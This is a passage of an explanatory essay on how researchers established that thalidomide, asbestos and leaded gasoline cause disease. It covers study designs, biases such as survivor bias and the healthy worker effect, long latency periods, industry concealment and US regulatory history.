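| Thumb with an extra bone | 32–36 |

Doctors usually count pregnancy from the last menstrual period, which adds about two weeks and puts the whole sensitive period at roughly days 34 to 50. Around day 34, a woman with a regular cycle may be less than a week late and not yet know she is pregnant.

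### How strong was the evidence?

The first formal studies came out in 1962 and 1963, and University of Pittsburgh course notes summarize three of them. Lenz and Knapp found that 41 of 46 mothers of children with missing or severely shortened limbs had taken thalidomide. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell from this figure how common the drug was among other mothers.

In a case-control study by the German pediatrician Weicker and his colleagues, 34 of 50 mothers of affected children had taken thalidomide, compared with 2 of 90 mothers in the control group. The odds of exposure were 34 to 16 in the first group and 2 to 88 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 94.

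McBride started instead with mothers who had been given the drug. Of the 41 babies whose mothers had received it at the hospital in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy, 14 (34 percent) had limb defects, compared with 52 (0.24 percent) of 21,485 other babies. The relative risk was about 140. Confounding can easily double a rate, as smoking did in the varnish example, but it is hard to think of a hidden factor that could multiply it by 140.

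### What delayed the connection

Weicker could have found the answer three months earlier. By August 1961 he had detailed histories of 20 affected children, and Contergan appeared in five of them. He dropped the idea that the drug was responsible because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely, and there was no phocomelia in the United States. His reasoning was sound, since a drug that millions of Americans had taken without such births would have been an unlikely cause. But the FDA had not approved thalidomide, so the absence of an American epidemic was consistent with the drug being the cause.

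Five in 20 was also weak evidence without a comparison group, because as far as Weicker knew, a quarter of all pregnant women in West Germany might have taken Contergan. Only 2 in 90 of his later controls had taken it, and if he had already had those controls, even the first 20 histories would have given an odds ratio of about 15.

The mothers' accounts of what drugs they had taken were incomplete. Tantibanchachai reports that about 20 percent of the mothers mentioned thalidomide when Lenz first sent out questionnaires, and that half did when he asked about it by name. Thalidomide was easy to forget because it was a sleeping pill sold without a prescription. Schulte-Hillen's wife Linde at first did not remember taking Contergan, but then recalled that her father had died when she was one month pregnant and that the whole family had taken a sedative after the funeral. Other women could not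 have known they had taken it, because some combination remedies contained thalidomide without naming it.

Asking about a drug by name can also produce the opposite error, because parents of a disabled child may try harder to remember than other parents do. This is less of a problem for McBride's figures because they came from women who had received the drug at the hospital.

West Germany had few ways to detect that thalidomide caused birth defects. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, a history of a later dispute about birth defects, describes a country with no effective drug law, little information on side effects and poor communication between scientists and clinicians. It reports that thalidomide affected some 5,000 children there, out of at least 10,000 worldwide.

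Some specialists were still unconvinced after the withdrawal. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, perhaps the leading authority on the causes of birth defects, doubted that thalidomide was responsible. Some mothers had taken it and had normal children, some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it, and experiments on rats had not produced similar deformities. These were reasonable objections to a claim only a few months old. But a woman who took the drug only after day 50, when the sensitive period had ended, could have a child with normal limbs. Some mothers had forgotten taking it or had taken it in unlabeled remedies, and rats turned out to be poor predictors of the drug's effects in humans.

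### Why the end of the epidemic settled the matter

Thalidomide does its damage between about day 34 and day 50 after the last menstrual period, and a pregnancy lasts about 280 days from the same starting point, so an affected child is born roughly eight months after the mother takes the drug. If thalidomide was the cause, births of affected children should have stopped around the end of July 1962, apart from a few whose mothers had used leftover tablets. According to Sydney University Press, the epidemic ended suddenly eight months after the withdrawal.

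When nine Grünenthal executives went on trial seven years after the disaster, Lenz showed the court a graph in which cases of phocomelia followed the curve of thalidomide sales with a delay of eight months, as Time reported. The rise in cases alone is weaker evidence than the fall, because sales of many new products were rising in the late 1950s. Fallout or a virus might also have increased and then died away, but any other cause would have had to disappear in the same weeks in which the company withdrew the drug. Warkany himself later wrote that the real proof was that the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal.

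The defense lawyers argued that statistics cannot prove a cause, and that nobody could link the drug to a child's deformity without knowing how it acted in the body. Lenz replied that they were asking for a perfection that medicine cannot offer. If regulators had accepted the lawyers' standard, they would have waited about half a century to act. Kim and Scialli cite a count of more than 30 mechanisms proposed between 1966 and 2003. In 2010, researchers identified cereblon, a protein that thalidomide attaches to, as a likely part of the explanation.

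Later cases in Brazil confirmed that thalidomide causes birth defects. Doctors there use the drug to treat complications of leprosy, and some patients have shared their tablets with other people. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports a new generation of children in Brazil with damage similar to that seen in the first generation.

### Tests on pregnant animals

Vargesson notes that people still dispute exactly what testing Grünenthal did before selling thalidomide, and that the company says it met the standards of the time. But Botting says nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people used it. George Somers, the Distillers pharmacologist who had doubted the early toxicity results, began testing it on pregnant animals in November 1961, after hearing from Lenz and McBride.

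Somers published his results on 28 April 1962. Pregnant rabbits given 150 mg/kg of thalidomide had young with shortened front legs and deformed hind legs, and he later got the same result with 30 mg/kg. The work had taken about five months. If Distillers had started it when McBride first raised the alarm in June 1961, Somers might have had these results by the time Lenz telephoned Grünenthal.

The results in rats were more confusing. Some researchers produced deformed rat fetuses within the next few months, but more often the embryos died in the womb and the mother's body absorbed them. An investigator who looked only at the newborns would have seen smaller litters of healthy pups.

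Other experiments found no effect, and Botting blames much of this on poor technique. Laboratory animals usually give birth at night and eat deformed young, so the evidence may be gone by morning unless the investigator delivers the litter by Cesarean section. Bone defects are also hard to see in small fetuses. King and Kendrick found twice as many defects in rats after staining the skeletons with a red dye.

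Thalidomide also complicated testing because it breaks down rapidly in water that is not acidic, leaving 12 inactive products. Grünenthal's 1957 British patent wrongly described the drug as soluble in strong alkali, which destroys it at once. One team injected rabbits with a thalidomide solution and saw no deformities. When another scientist, Schumacher, repeated the procedure, he found that much of the drug had decomposed during preparation. The first team accepted this as the explanation for its result.

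Species also differ in how sensitive they are to thalidomide, so technique is only part of the explanation. Kim and Scialli describe an experiment in which researchers exposed rabbit and rat embryos to the same concentrations of the drug in the laboratory. At about twice the peak level found in patients, the rabbit embryos lost half of their glutathione, a substance that protects cells from damage, while the rat embryos lost none. Mice are also less sensitive than rabbits and monkeys, and Vargesson says nobody knows why.

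So testing thalidomide on pregnant animals before sale would have revealed the harm only if the company had chosen a susceptible species or examined a less susceptible one carefully. Botting has no doubt that the British test guidelines of the early 1960s would have detected it. He is probably right, because they called for testing rabbits as well as mice or rats, delivering the fetuses before term and staining their skeletons. A rat breeding test like the one Berger ran on meprobamate might have shown only small litters.

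## Why did it take decades to establish what asbestos does?

The diseases that asbestos causes usually appear decades after the first exposure, whereas a child harmed by thalidomide was born about eight months after the mother took the drug. Doctors also had to link asbestos to three diseases separately. They established around 1930 that the dust causes asbestosis, around 1950 that it causes lung cancer, and in the early 1960s that it causes mesothelioma. By then manufacturers had been selling products made of Canadian asbestos for about eighty years.

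### Asbestosis

The factory inspector Lucy Deane based her 1898 warning on her own observations and on cases of lung damage that doctors blamed on the work, without having carried out a study. According to Gee and Greenberg, she also proposed the kinds of mortality statistics that would help. Women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their reports circulated widely among policymakers and politicians, who ignored them without refuting them.

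In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs. The man had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, the first ten in the carding room, where machines combed the fiber. He said he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he started, and that the others had died at about thirty. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906, but said he had only the patient's word for it and had heard that factories now took considerable trouble over the dust. Nobody tried to check the story by tracing the nine coworkers, and the inquiry did not add asbestos to its list of causes.

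Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. The British Factory Department looked into asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. But by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer loses little by turning away a trade that later proves safe, so it can act on weaker evidence than a regulator that has to justify imposing costs on manufacturers.

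Asbestos disease was also hard to diagnose, because tuberculosis and pneumonia were common and could damage the lungs too. David Ozonoff, a professor of environmental health, explains that in the few early autopsies the patient always had another lung disease. Nobody could tell whether asbestos or an earlier infection had scarred the lungs. In 1928 Glasgow's medical officer, H. E. Seiler, reported an asbestos worker with scarred lungs and no infection. This report prompted E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector with expertise in dust control, to carry out the first epidemiological study of the industry.

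Merewether and Price examined 363 workers in British asbestos textile mills and published their results in 1930. About one in four had asbestosis. They had no comparison group from outside the industry, so they compared workers by length of service. None of those with less than four years had the disease, whereas about 80 percent of those with more than 20 years did, according to Ozonoff. (Gee and Greenberg give the second figure as 66 percent.) Infections could hardly explain this pattern, since new workers caught them too.

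Even these figures were probably too low, because Merewether and Price examined only people who were still at work. Suppose 100 people join a mill in the same year, and 60 of them develop the disease over the next twenty years. If 40 of those 60 have died or become too ill to work, an investigator will find 60 people at the mill, 20 of them ill. The disease will seem to affect a third of long-serving workers, when it has affected 60 percent of the people who joined. Epidemiologists call this survivor bias, and it is worst for the most serious diseases, because people with those diseases leave the workplace soonest.

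Britain introduced dust controls, medical examinations and compensation in 1931, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under the asbestos regulations between then and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although the 1930 report had warned of significant danger in shipbuilding, electrical work and insulation.

### Lung cancer

In the dustiest early mills, asbestosis could kill a worker within a decade. Lung cancer usually took at least 15 or 20 years to develop, so many workers died before they could get it. Ozonoff points out that the cancers became visible only when exposures fell and workers lived longer.

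Reports of individual patients with both asbestosis and lung cancer began to appear in the mid-1930s. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, reports that the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12 percent of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer. They also produced lung tumors in mice by making them inhale white asbestos. In 1943 the German government made people with asbestosis eligible for compensation if they developed lung cancer. Scientists elsewhere took little notice of German research on asbestos and cancer. *Mesothelioma and asbestos, fifty years of evidence* (Riva, Carnevale and colleagues, 2010) cites a historian who attributes this partly to the stigma of Nazism and partly to the conservatism of postwar epidemiologists, who wanted large numbers of cases.

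Merewether, by then Britain's chief inspector of factories, reported on a larger set of cases in 1949. Officials had recorded 235 deaths of people with asbestosis over the previous two decades or so, and 31 of these people (13.2 percent) also had cancer of the lung or its lining. The figure was 1.32 percent among people who died with silicosis, a disease caused by silica dust that also scars the lungs. If any scarring led to cancer, or if pathologists simply found more tumors when they examined dusty lungs, the two figures should have been similar. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* reported the result in an editorial the same year, and Ozonoff dates general medical recognition of the link from then.

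Others date it from a study by the epidemiologist Richard Doll. Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, had investigated cancer deaths around its Rochdale factory three times and found no excess, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked Doll to investigate. *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (Doll, 1955) followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they were likely to breathe the dust. Based on the death rates of the whole male population, Doll expected 15.4 deaths, including 0.8 from lung cancer. There were 39, including 11 from lung cancer. The group was small, but the probability of 11 or more lung cancer deaths occurring by chance would have been about one in a billion.

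The men Doll studied had all started work by the early 1930s, mostly before the dust controls, so the company could argue that the danger was over. Nobody could yet test this, because hardly anyone had worked under the new conditions for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to appear. By the time enough workers had, the factory had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". In 1964, researchers still following the Rochdale workers suggested that the special dangers of the job might have disappeared completely, but it was much too early to judge.

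Smoking made it even harder to attribute lung cancer to asbestos. In a 1979 study that Gee and Greenberg cite, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50. If half of a workforce smoked, about ten of every eleven lung cancers would occur in smokers, and a company could blame cigarettes for each of them. The British government did not compensate workers for asbestos lung cancer until about thirty years after Doll's paper, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

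### Mesothelioma

Mesothelioma was so rare that some pathologists doubted it was a separate disease and thought these tumors had spread from other organs. In 1956 Chris Wagner, a pathologist in Johannesburg, examined the body of a man who had been diagnosed with tuberculosis of the lining of the lung. He found a mesothelioma and asbestos in the lung. Meanwhile Christopher Sleggs, who ran a tuberculosis hospital in Kimberley, had noticed that some patients with this diagnosis always died, and that they all came from the asbestos-mining hills to the west. He asked a surgeon, Paul Marchand, to take tissue samples from living patients, and Wagner found mesothelioma in many of them.

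*Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 patients with pleural mesothelioma, all but one of whom had probably been in contact with blue asbestos. By contrast, pathologists had found no such tumor in 10,000 lungs they examined over five years. But the study had no comparison group of people without the disease, and many healthy people in a mining district would have breathed asbestos too.

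The three doctors were cautious about their finding. Only eight of the patients had a documented exposure at work, and the evidence for the others was circumstantial, such as having lived near a mine. There were also no known cases near the asbestos mines of the Transvaal, another part of South Africa. Riva and colleagues cite a later explanation, that the Transvaal communities were poor and isolated and had no chest specialists. When doctors looked there seriously in the 1980s, they found many cases.

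Newhouse and Thompson (1965), a case-control study in London, supplied the missing comparison. The study obtained full work and residential histories for 76 mesothelioma patients from one hospital. Forty of them had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with 9 of 76 patients with other diseases, an odds ratio of about 8. Of the mesothelioma patients with no exposure at work or at home, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. The earliest death in the series was in 1917, so cases had been accumulating in the hospital's files for nearly half a century.

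### What union records revealed

Irving Selikoff, a chest physician in Paterson, New Jersey, had 17 patients from one asbestos factory, and 15 of them had diseases caused by asbestos. The company refused to let him see its records, so he turned to the union of insulation workers, who fitted asbestos around pipes and boilers. Most earlier studies had covered miners and factory workers, and it was unclear whether people who only used the products were also in danger.

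*Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) traced 632 men through 1962, all of whom had entered the trade before 1943. Lawrence Garfinkel recounted in 1984 that union headquarters had information on the men's ages, dates of employment, deaths and causes of death. The investigators could therefore reconstruct twenty years of follow-up without waiting for it. They restricted the analysis to men with at least 20 years in the trade and compared their deaths with those expected from the rates for white American men.

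| Period | All deaths: observed | All deaths: expected | Cancer of lung or pleura: observed | Cancer of lung or pleura: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

Cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung) killed 45 men, compared with 6.6 expected. Four of the 255 deaths were from mesothelioma, a very high number for such a rare disease. Deaths from cancer of the stomach, colon and rectum were about three times the expected number. All other cancers together caused 21 deaths, compared with 20.5 expected, so the excess was not due to a general tendency to record insulation workers' deaths as cancer.

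In the first five years, fewer of the men died than expected. Men who can do building work are healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect. An investigator who stopped in 1947 and counted only total deaths would have concluded that insulation workers were unusually healthy, even though they already had far more lung cancers than expected.

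Smoking cannot explain the excess either. If half of American men smoked, and smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10, the average man would have 5.5 times a non-smoker's risk. Men in a trade where everyone smoked would then have less than twice the average risk, but the insulation workers had almost seven times as many deaths as expected.

The union's list was useful because investigators could choose the men by when they had joined, before anyone knew who would become ill. Men who later retired or died remained in the study. A company that examined only its current employees would have missed them. Insulation workers also moved between employers and building sites, so a single employer might have lost track even of healthy men. Old company records can work just as well if investigators use them to trace everyone ever hired, but Selikoff could not get such records.

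He also examined 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, and 339 of them (86 percent) had asbestosis. The asbestos cancer researcher Julian Peto later called it a "stupid mistake" that so many investigators had studied factories rather than the people who used the products.

### How slowly the deaths appear

Selikoff's group later followed the deaths of 17,800 members of the same union from 1967 to 1979. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, used these data to work out how the risk grows. They found that it depended on the time since a man's first exposure, and hardly at all on his age when he started. For men who had entered the trade between 1922 and 1946, this formula fitted well:

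annual mesothelioma death rate = b × t³·²

Here t is the number of years since first exposure, and b is a constant that depends on the type of asbestos and the amount of dust. For these insulation workers, b was 4.37 × 10⁻⁸. After 30 years, t³·² is about 53,300, and multiplying this by b gives 0.0023, or 2.3 deaths a year per 1,000 men. The background rate is about 1 or 2 cases per million people a year (Ross, 2016, *Software for Apportionment of Asbestos-Related Mesotheliomas*), so the insulation workers' rate was more than a thousand times higher.

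The rate rises steeply because of the exponent. When the time since first exposure doubles, the yearly rate becomes about nine times as high. Adding up the yearly rates gives the total number of deaths so far, which grows in proportion to t⁴·². The share of the deaths expected by year 50 that have already happened by year t is therefore (t ÷ 50)⁴·², ignoring deaths from other causes:

| Years since first exposure | Deaths per year per 1,000 men | Total deaths so far per 1,000 men | Share of deaths expected by year 50 |
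|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 2% |
| 30 | 2.3 | 17 | 12% |
| 40 | 5.8 | 56 | 39% |
| 50 | 11.9 | 142 | 100% |

If a firm had hired 500 men on the same day and exposed them to as much dust as these insulation workers, it would almost certainly have seen no mesotheliomas after ten years. The expected total after twenty years would be one or two, with about a one in five chance of none. It would rise to about 8 by year 30 and about 71 by year 50. The firm could truthfully report no mesotheliomas for two decades while most of the eventual deaths were still to come. The problem is worse in a growing industry, because most workers at any given time were hired recently.

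The formula overstates deaths in the first 15 years, so even fewer early deaths would be visible than the table suggests. The exponent of 3.2 is also approximate, and Peto and colleagues thought the true value lay between 3 and 4. Ross describes an alternative formula with no risk for the first ten years and a rate that then grows with the square of the time since year ten. With that formula, about 1.6 percent of deaths are visible at 20 years and about 12.5 percent at 30 years, so the choice of formula makes little difference to the main result.

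What happens after 40 years is less certain. Berry, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom*, followed 6,489 men and 419 women who had worked at a blue-asbestos mine and mill in Western Australia between 1943 and 1966. About three quarters worked there for less than a year. Doctors had reported one mesothelioma among the workers by the time the mine closed in 1966, and a second in 1969. By the end of 2008 there had been 329.

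The time from starting work at Wittenoom to diagnosis averaged 35.4 years and ranged from just under 13 to 58. The average will rise as more cases appear among the survivors. About 5 percent of the cases had appeared within 20 years and 27 percent within 30. These shares are higher than those in the table, partly because many workers died of other causes before mesothelioma could develop. The rate also leveled off 40 to 50 years after first exposure, perhaps because the lungs slowly clear some of the durable fibers. A simple power formula based on the deaths up to 1986 predicted 509 deaths among the men by 2008, but there were 302. A version that allowed for the gradual loss of fibers predicted 297.

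The investigators also had to search for a long time to find the cases. More than 1,000 of the workers were Italian migrants, and some went home after leaving the mine. The investigators traced 304 of them in Italy, where 181 had died. If they had searched only Australian records, they would have assumed that the 181 were still alive.

Asbestosis can also develop slowly. In *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea*, Kang and colleagues (2025) found an average of 45 to 46 years between first exposure and diagnosis in 1,110 patients. Lower exposures than in the early British mills probably explain part of the difference. But the Korean cases came from a program that began collecting them in 2009, so people who became ill quickly and died before then are missing.

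### What the companies withheld

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces the modern era of asbestos litigation to a 1973 American appeals court decision in the case of an insulation worker named Borel. Lawyers for sick workers then obtained internal company papers, including letters from 1935, when the editor of a trade magazine wanted to publish an article about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the recipient, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos company, agreed.

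The companies also controlled research they paid for. From 1936 a group of them financed animal experiments by Leroy Gardner at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that the results belonged to the sponsors. By 1943 Gardner had found lung tumors in 9 of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibers. The sample was very small and the experiment lacked adequate controls. These flaws were a reason to repeat the experiment, but Gardner's successors left the tumors out when they published the Saranac work in 1951, after his death. Gee and Greenberg note that by about 1949 the industry had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice.

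In Britain, Turner Brothers' directors tried and failed to stop Doll from publishing the study they had asked for. A representative of an American trade association called Selikoff a "disturbing sore thumb". Wagner left South Africa shortly after his 1960 paper. Riva and colleagues say this may have been an unwanted exile caused by the asbestos industry's reaction, though it may also have been a deserved promotion.

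Lawyers choose the most damaging documents from a company's files, so these papers are not a fair sample of what executives wrote. They prove, however, that some executives knew about asbestosis and wanted to keep it quiet. It is harder to say how many years this secrecy added to the delay. Anyone could read Merewether and Price's report in 1930, and American doctors could read about the cancers in their main medical journal in 1949. Secrecy probably did more harm to the workers, who did not read medical journals and depended on their employers for warnings. After Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims, one of its former directors argued that research, insistent warnings and strict dust control could have saved lives, and probably the company.

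### Asbestos in 2026

Asbestos still kills many people. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma* (Huh, Chae and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of about 30,000 deaths from mesothelioma worldwide in 2016 and about 180,000 from lung cancer due to asbestos. Mines produced about 2 million tonnes of asbestos in 1998 and still produced more than 1 million tonnes a year in the early 2020s, with Russia the largest producer. Much of it goes to developing countries, where the resulting cancers will mostly appear after 2050.

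The United States has only recently banned the remaining uses of new white asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of that rule in 1991. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule that phases out white asbestos in brakes, gaskets and the equipment that makes chlorine, but does not require its removal from existing buildings. The agency considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

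Chemical industry associations challenged the rule as too strict, while a union, firefighters and public health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring the case. The rule remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it is lawful. Another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, so a later challenge to the asbestos rule might succeed.

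To have standing, a challenger must show an actual or imminent injury. The firefighters cited government data showing that they develop mesothelioma at twice the normal rate, but Gelman reports that the court considered their claim of increased risk too speculative. People who breathe asbestos today will find it hard to show such an injury, because most of those who develop mesothelioma will not be diagnosed for decades.

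## How did lead from gasoline harm whole populations without being noticed?

Physicians have known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* takes its title from Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army. In 1768 George Baker traced yearly outbreaks of colic in Devon to lead in the cider mills. In the early twentieth century the American doctor Alice Hamilton found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois. When General Motors proposed adding lead to gasoline, people agreed that lead could be harmful but disputed whether the small amounts in street air would be. For about forty years hardly anyone outside the industry studied this, and the industry's main researcher used comparison groups that had also been exposed to lead.

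### Warnings and deaths, 1922–1924

General Motors researchers discovered in December 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the company whether it had considered public health. Thomas Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923 as "Ethyl", a name that did not include the word "lead".

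The first known victims were the workers who made the additive. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports seven deaths at General Motors and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the fall of 1924, which outsiders took for unconnected accidents. In late October 1924, five men died within a week at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, and about 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. Some of the men became violent, and others snatched at imaginary insects. These counts vary, even within Kovarik's article.

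These deaths made front pages around the world, but the public faced a different danger. The workers had breathed concentrated tetraethyl lead vapor, whereas an engine burns most of the additive and emits fine particles of other lead compounds. Companies wrongly argued that the diluted product was therefore safe. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, feared that a faulty car could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along Fifth Avenue, but the harm to the public turned out to be much less dramatic.

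General Motors had already paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, under a contract that gave the industry control over publication. The bureau reported just after the fifth death that the danger of lead building up in streets was "seemingly remote". Hamilton and other critics pointed out that the experimenters had ventilated the cages and kept lead dust from accumulating, so the tests could not show the effects of a buildup.

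### The conference of 1925 and the study of 252 men

Henderson made a much better prediction in a speech on 21 April 1925, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes. He said lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. He also thought 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognize poisoning from inhaled lead, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

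The Surgeon General held a conference in Washington on 20 May. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. That would be a fair argument about a poison that acts within days, but lead accumulates in the body. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, replied that only long and careful study could show the product was safe. Hamilton asked how anyone could control the use of leaded gasoline across a whole country when even strictly run factories could not prevent lead poisoning.

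The companies also said they had no alternative. But in 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30 percent alcohol, and had praised alcohol for preventing knock. His main reservation was alcohol's cost, since a penny's worth of lead additive treated a gallon. The organizers of the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline had planned to spend several days on alternatives, but the conference ended in less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales until a committee of medical experts could report.

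The committee had seven months and relied on a study of 252 drivers, garage and filling station attendants, and factory workers. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious signs of lead poisoning, such as weak muscles or a blue line on the gums. All were working adults, so the study could not show what lead did to children.

To estimate the public's exposure, the committee relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. This could be true only for a short time. At 2.2 grams of lead per gallon, the American average in 1973, a car that burned 600 gallons a year would have collected nearly a kilogram of lead in its engine every year. In reality deposits build up at first, and after that most of the lead leaves through the exhaust. Reed Hunt, a committee member, used the test to estimate that people would breathe air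 with about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. A 1961 government survey of three cities found at least 1.4, or 70 times as much. (Kovarik gives the survey's unit as milligrams, evidently by mistake.)

In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease in some people. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but the Public Health Service never did the follow-up research. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1930s at least 70 percent of American gasoline contained lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling Ethyl gasoline dangerous.

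### Kehoe's case for a safe threshold

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati, was the leading authority on lead for the next four decades. He was also Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had founded.

Kehoe argued that people have always taken in lead with their food and water because it occurs naturally in rock and soil. He found it in everyone he tested. In his experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts for months or years, and he concluded that the body eventually excretes as much lead as it absorbs. He found no symptoms in adults below about 80 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood (µg/dL), or in children below 60. He estimated that people took in about a third of a milligram of lead a day from food and drink, and as little as a twentieth of that from air. On this view, traffic added only slightly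 to an amount the body could already handle.

Kehoe's argument was serious, because many substances are harmless in small enough doses and he had measurements from human subjects when his critics mostly had predictions. But someone who takes in a lot of lead every day can excrete it as fast as they take it in and still have much more of it in their body than someone who takes in little. He also set his threshold at the level where a doctor could find symptoms in a physical examination, which would not have detected a loss of five IQ points in a child.

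The comparison groups were a further problem. In an early study, Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead at the Dayton plant with men who had other jobs there. He found lead in both groups and concluded that its presence was natural and could not be very harmful. But the second group might have breathed the fumes too, since they worked in the same plant.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Suppose 2 percent of people with almost no lead in their bodies have some nervous complaint, and the rate rises by one percentage point for every 10 µg/dL of lead in the blood. Then 6 percent of handlers with 40 µg/dL would have it, three times the rate among unexposed people. But 5 percent of coworkers with 30 µg/dL would have it too, so the handlers' relative risk compared with them would be only 1.2. In a study of 100 men per group, that would be a difference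 of one case.

Kehoe eventually accepted that he had chosen the wrong controls, and looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers' bodies, food and utensils, and took this as evidence that the lead was natural. But living far from traffic did not rule out other sources, such as the lead-glazed pottery common in Mexico.

### Patterson and the natural level

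Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem in the 1950s while working out the age of the Earth from the lead that forms in rocks as uranium decays. Lead from the laboratory air, the water, clothing and even his hair kept spoiling his measurements, so he had to develop much stricter methods for keeping it out of his samples.

Contamination like this can make very different samples look alike. If a laboratory accidentally adds 50 units of lead to everything it tests, a sample with 1 unit will measure 51 and one with 10 units will measure 60. The second sample has ten times as much lead as the first but appears to have only 18 percent more. Earlier researchers had contaminated their samples in this way, so they could not tell how little lead people and their surroundings had contained before industry.

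In a 1965 article, Patterson argued that researchers were using "normal" to mean two different things. He proposed "typical" for the amount of lead that most people then had and "natural" for the amount before human pollution. Needleman and Gee report that Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial blood level of 0.016 µg/dL, and Kehoe's threshold for children was nearly 4,000 times that.

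The journal asked Kehoe to review the manuscript. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. In 1966 both men testified to a Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said there was better evidence than ever that lead was not a present hazard. Patterson replied that natural processes moved about 10,000 tonnes of lead a year, while people released millions, and he criticized health agencies for relying on the industry's data. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

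Patterson had proved that people were exposed to far more lead than was natural, but he had not shown that it made anyone ill. Kehoe reasonably objected to a geochemist drawing medical conclusions. Researchers still had to establish how much of the lead in people's blood came from gasoline, and what it did to them at levels that caused no symptoms.

### The national blood survey

An unrelated problem helped answer the question about gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and General Motors chose to make them with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so new cars would need unleaded fuel.

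The EPA also wanted a limit based on health, partly in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. When it proposed one in February 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The agency issued a rule in 1973, and Ethyl and DuPont sued. A panel of appeals court judges overturned the rule in 1974, but the full court restored it in 1976, ruling that the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act without proof of actual harm.

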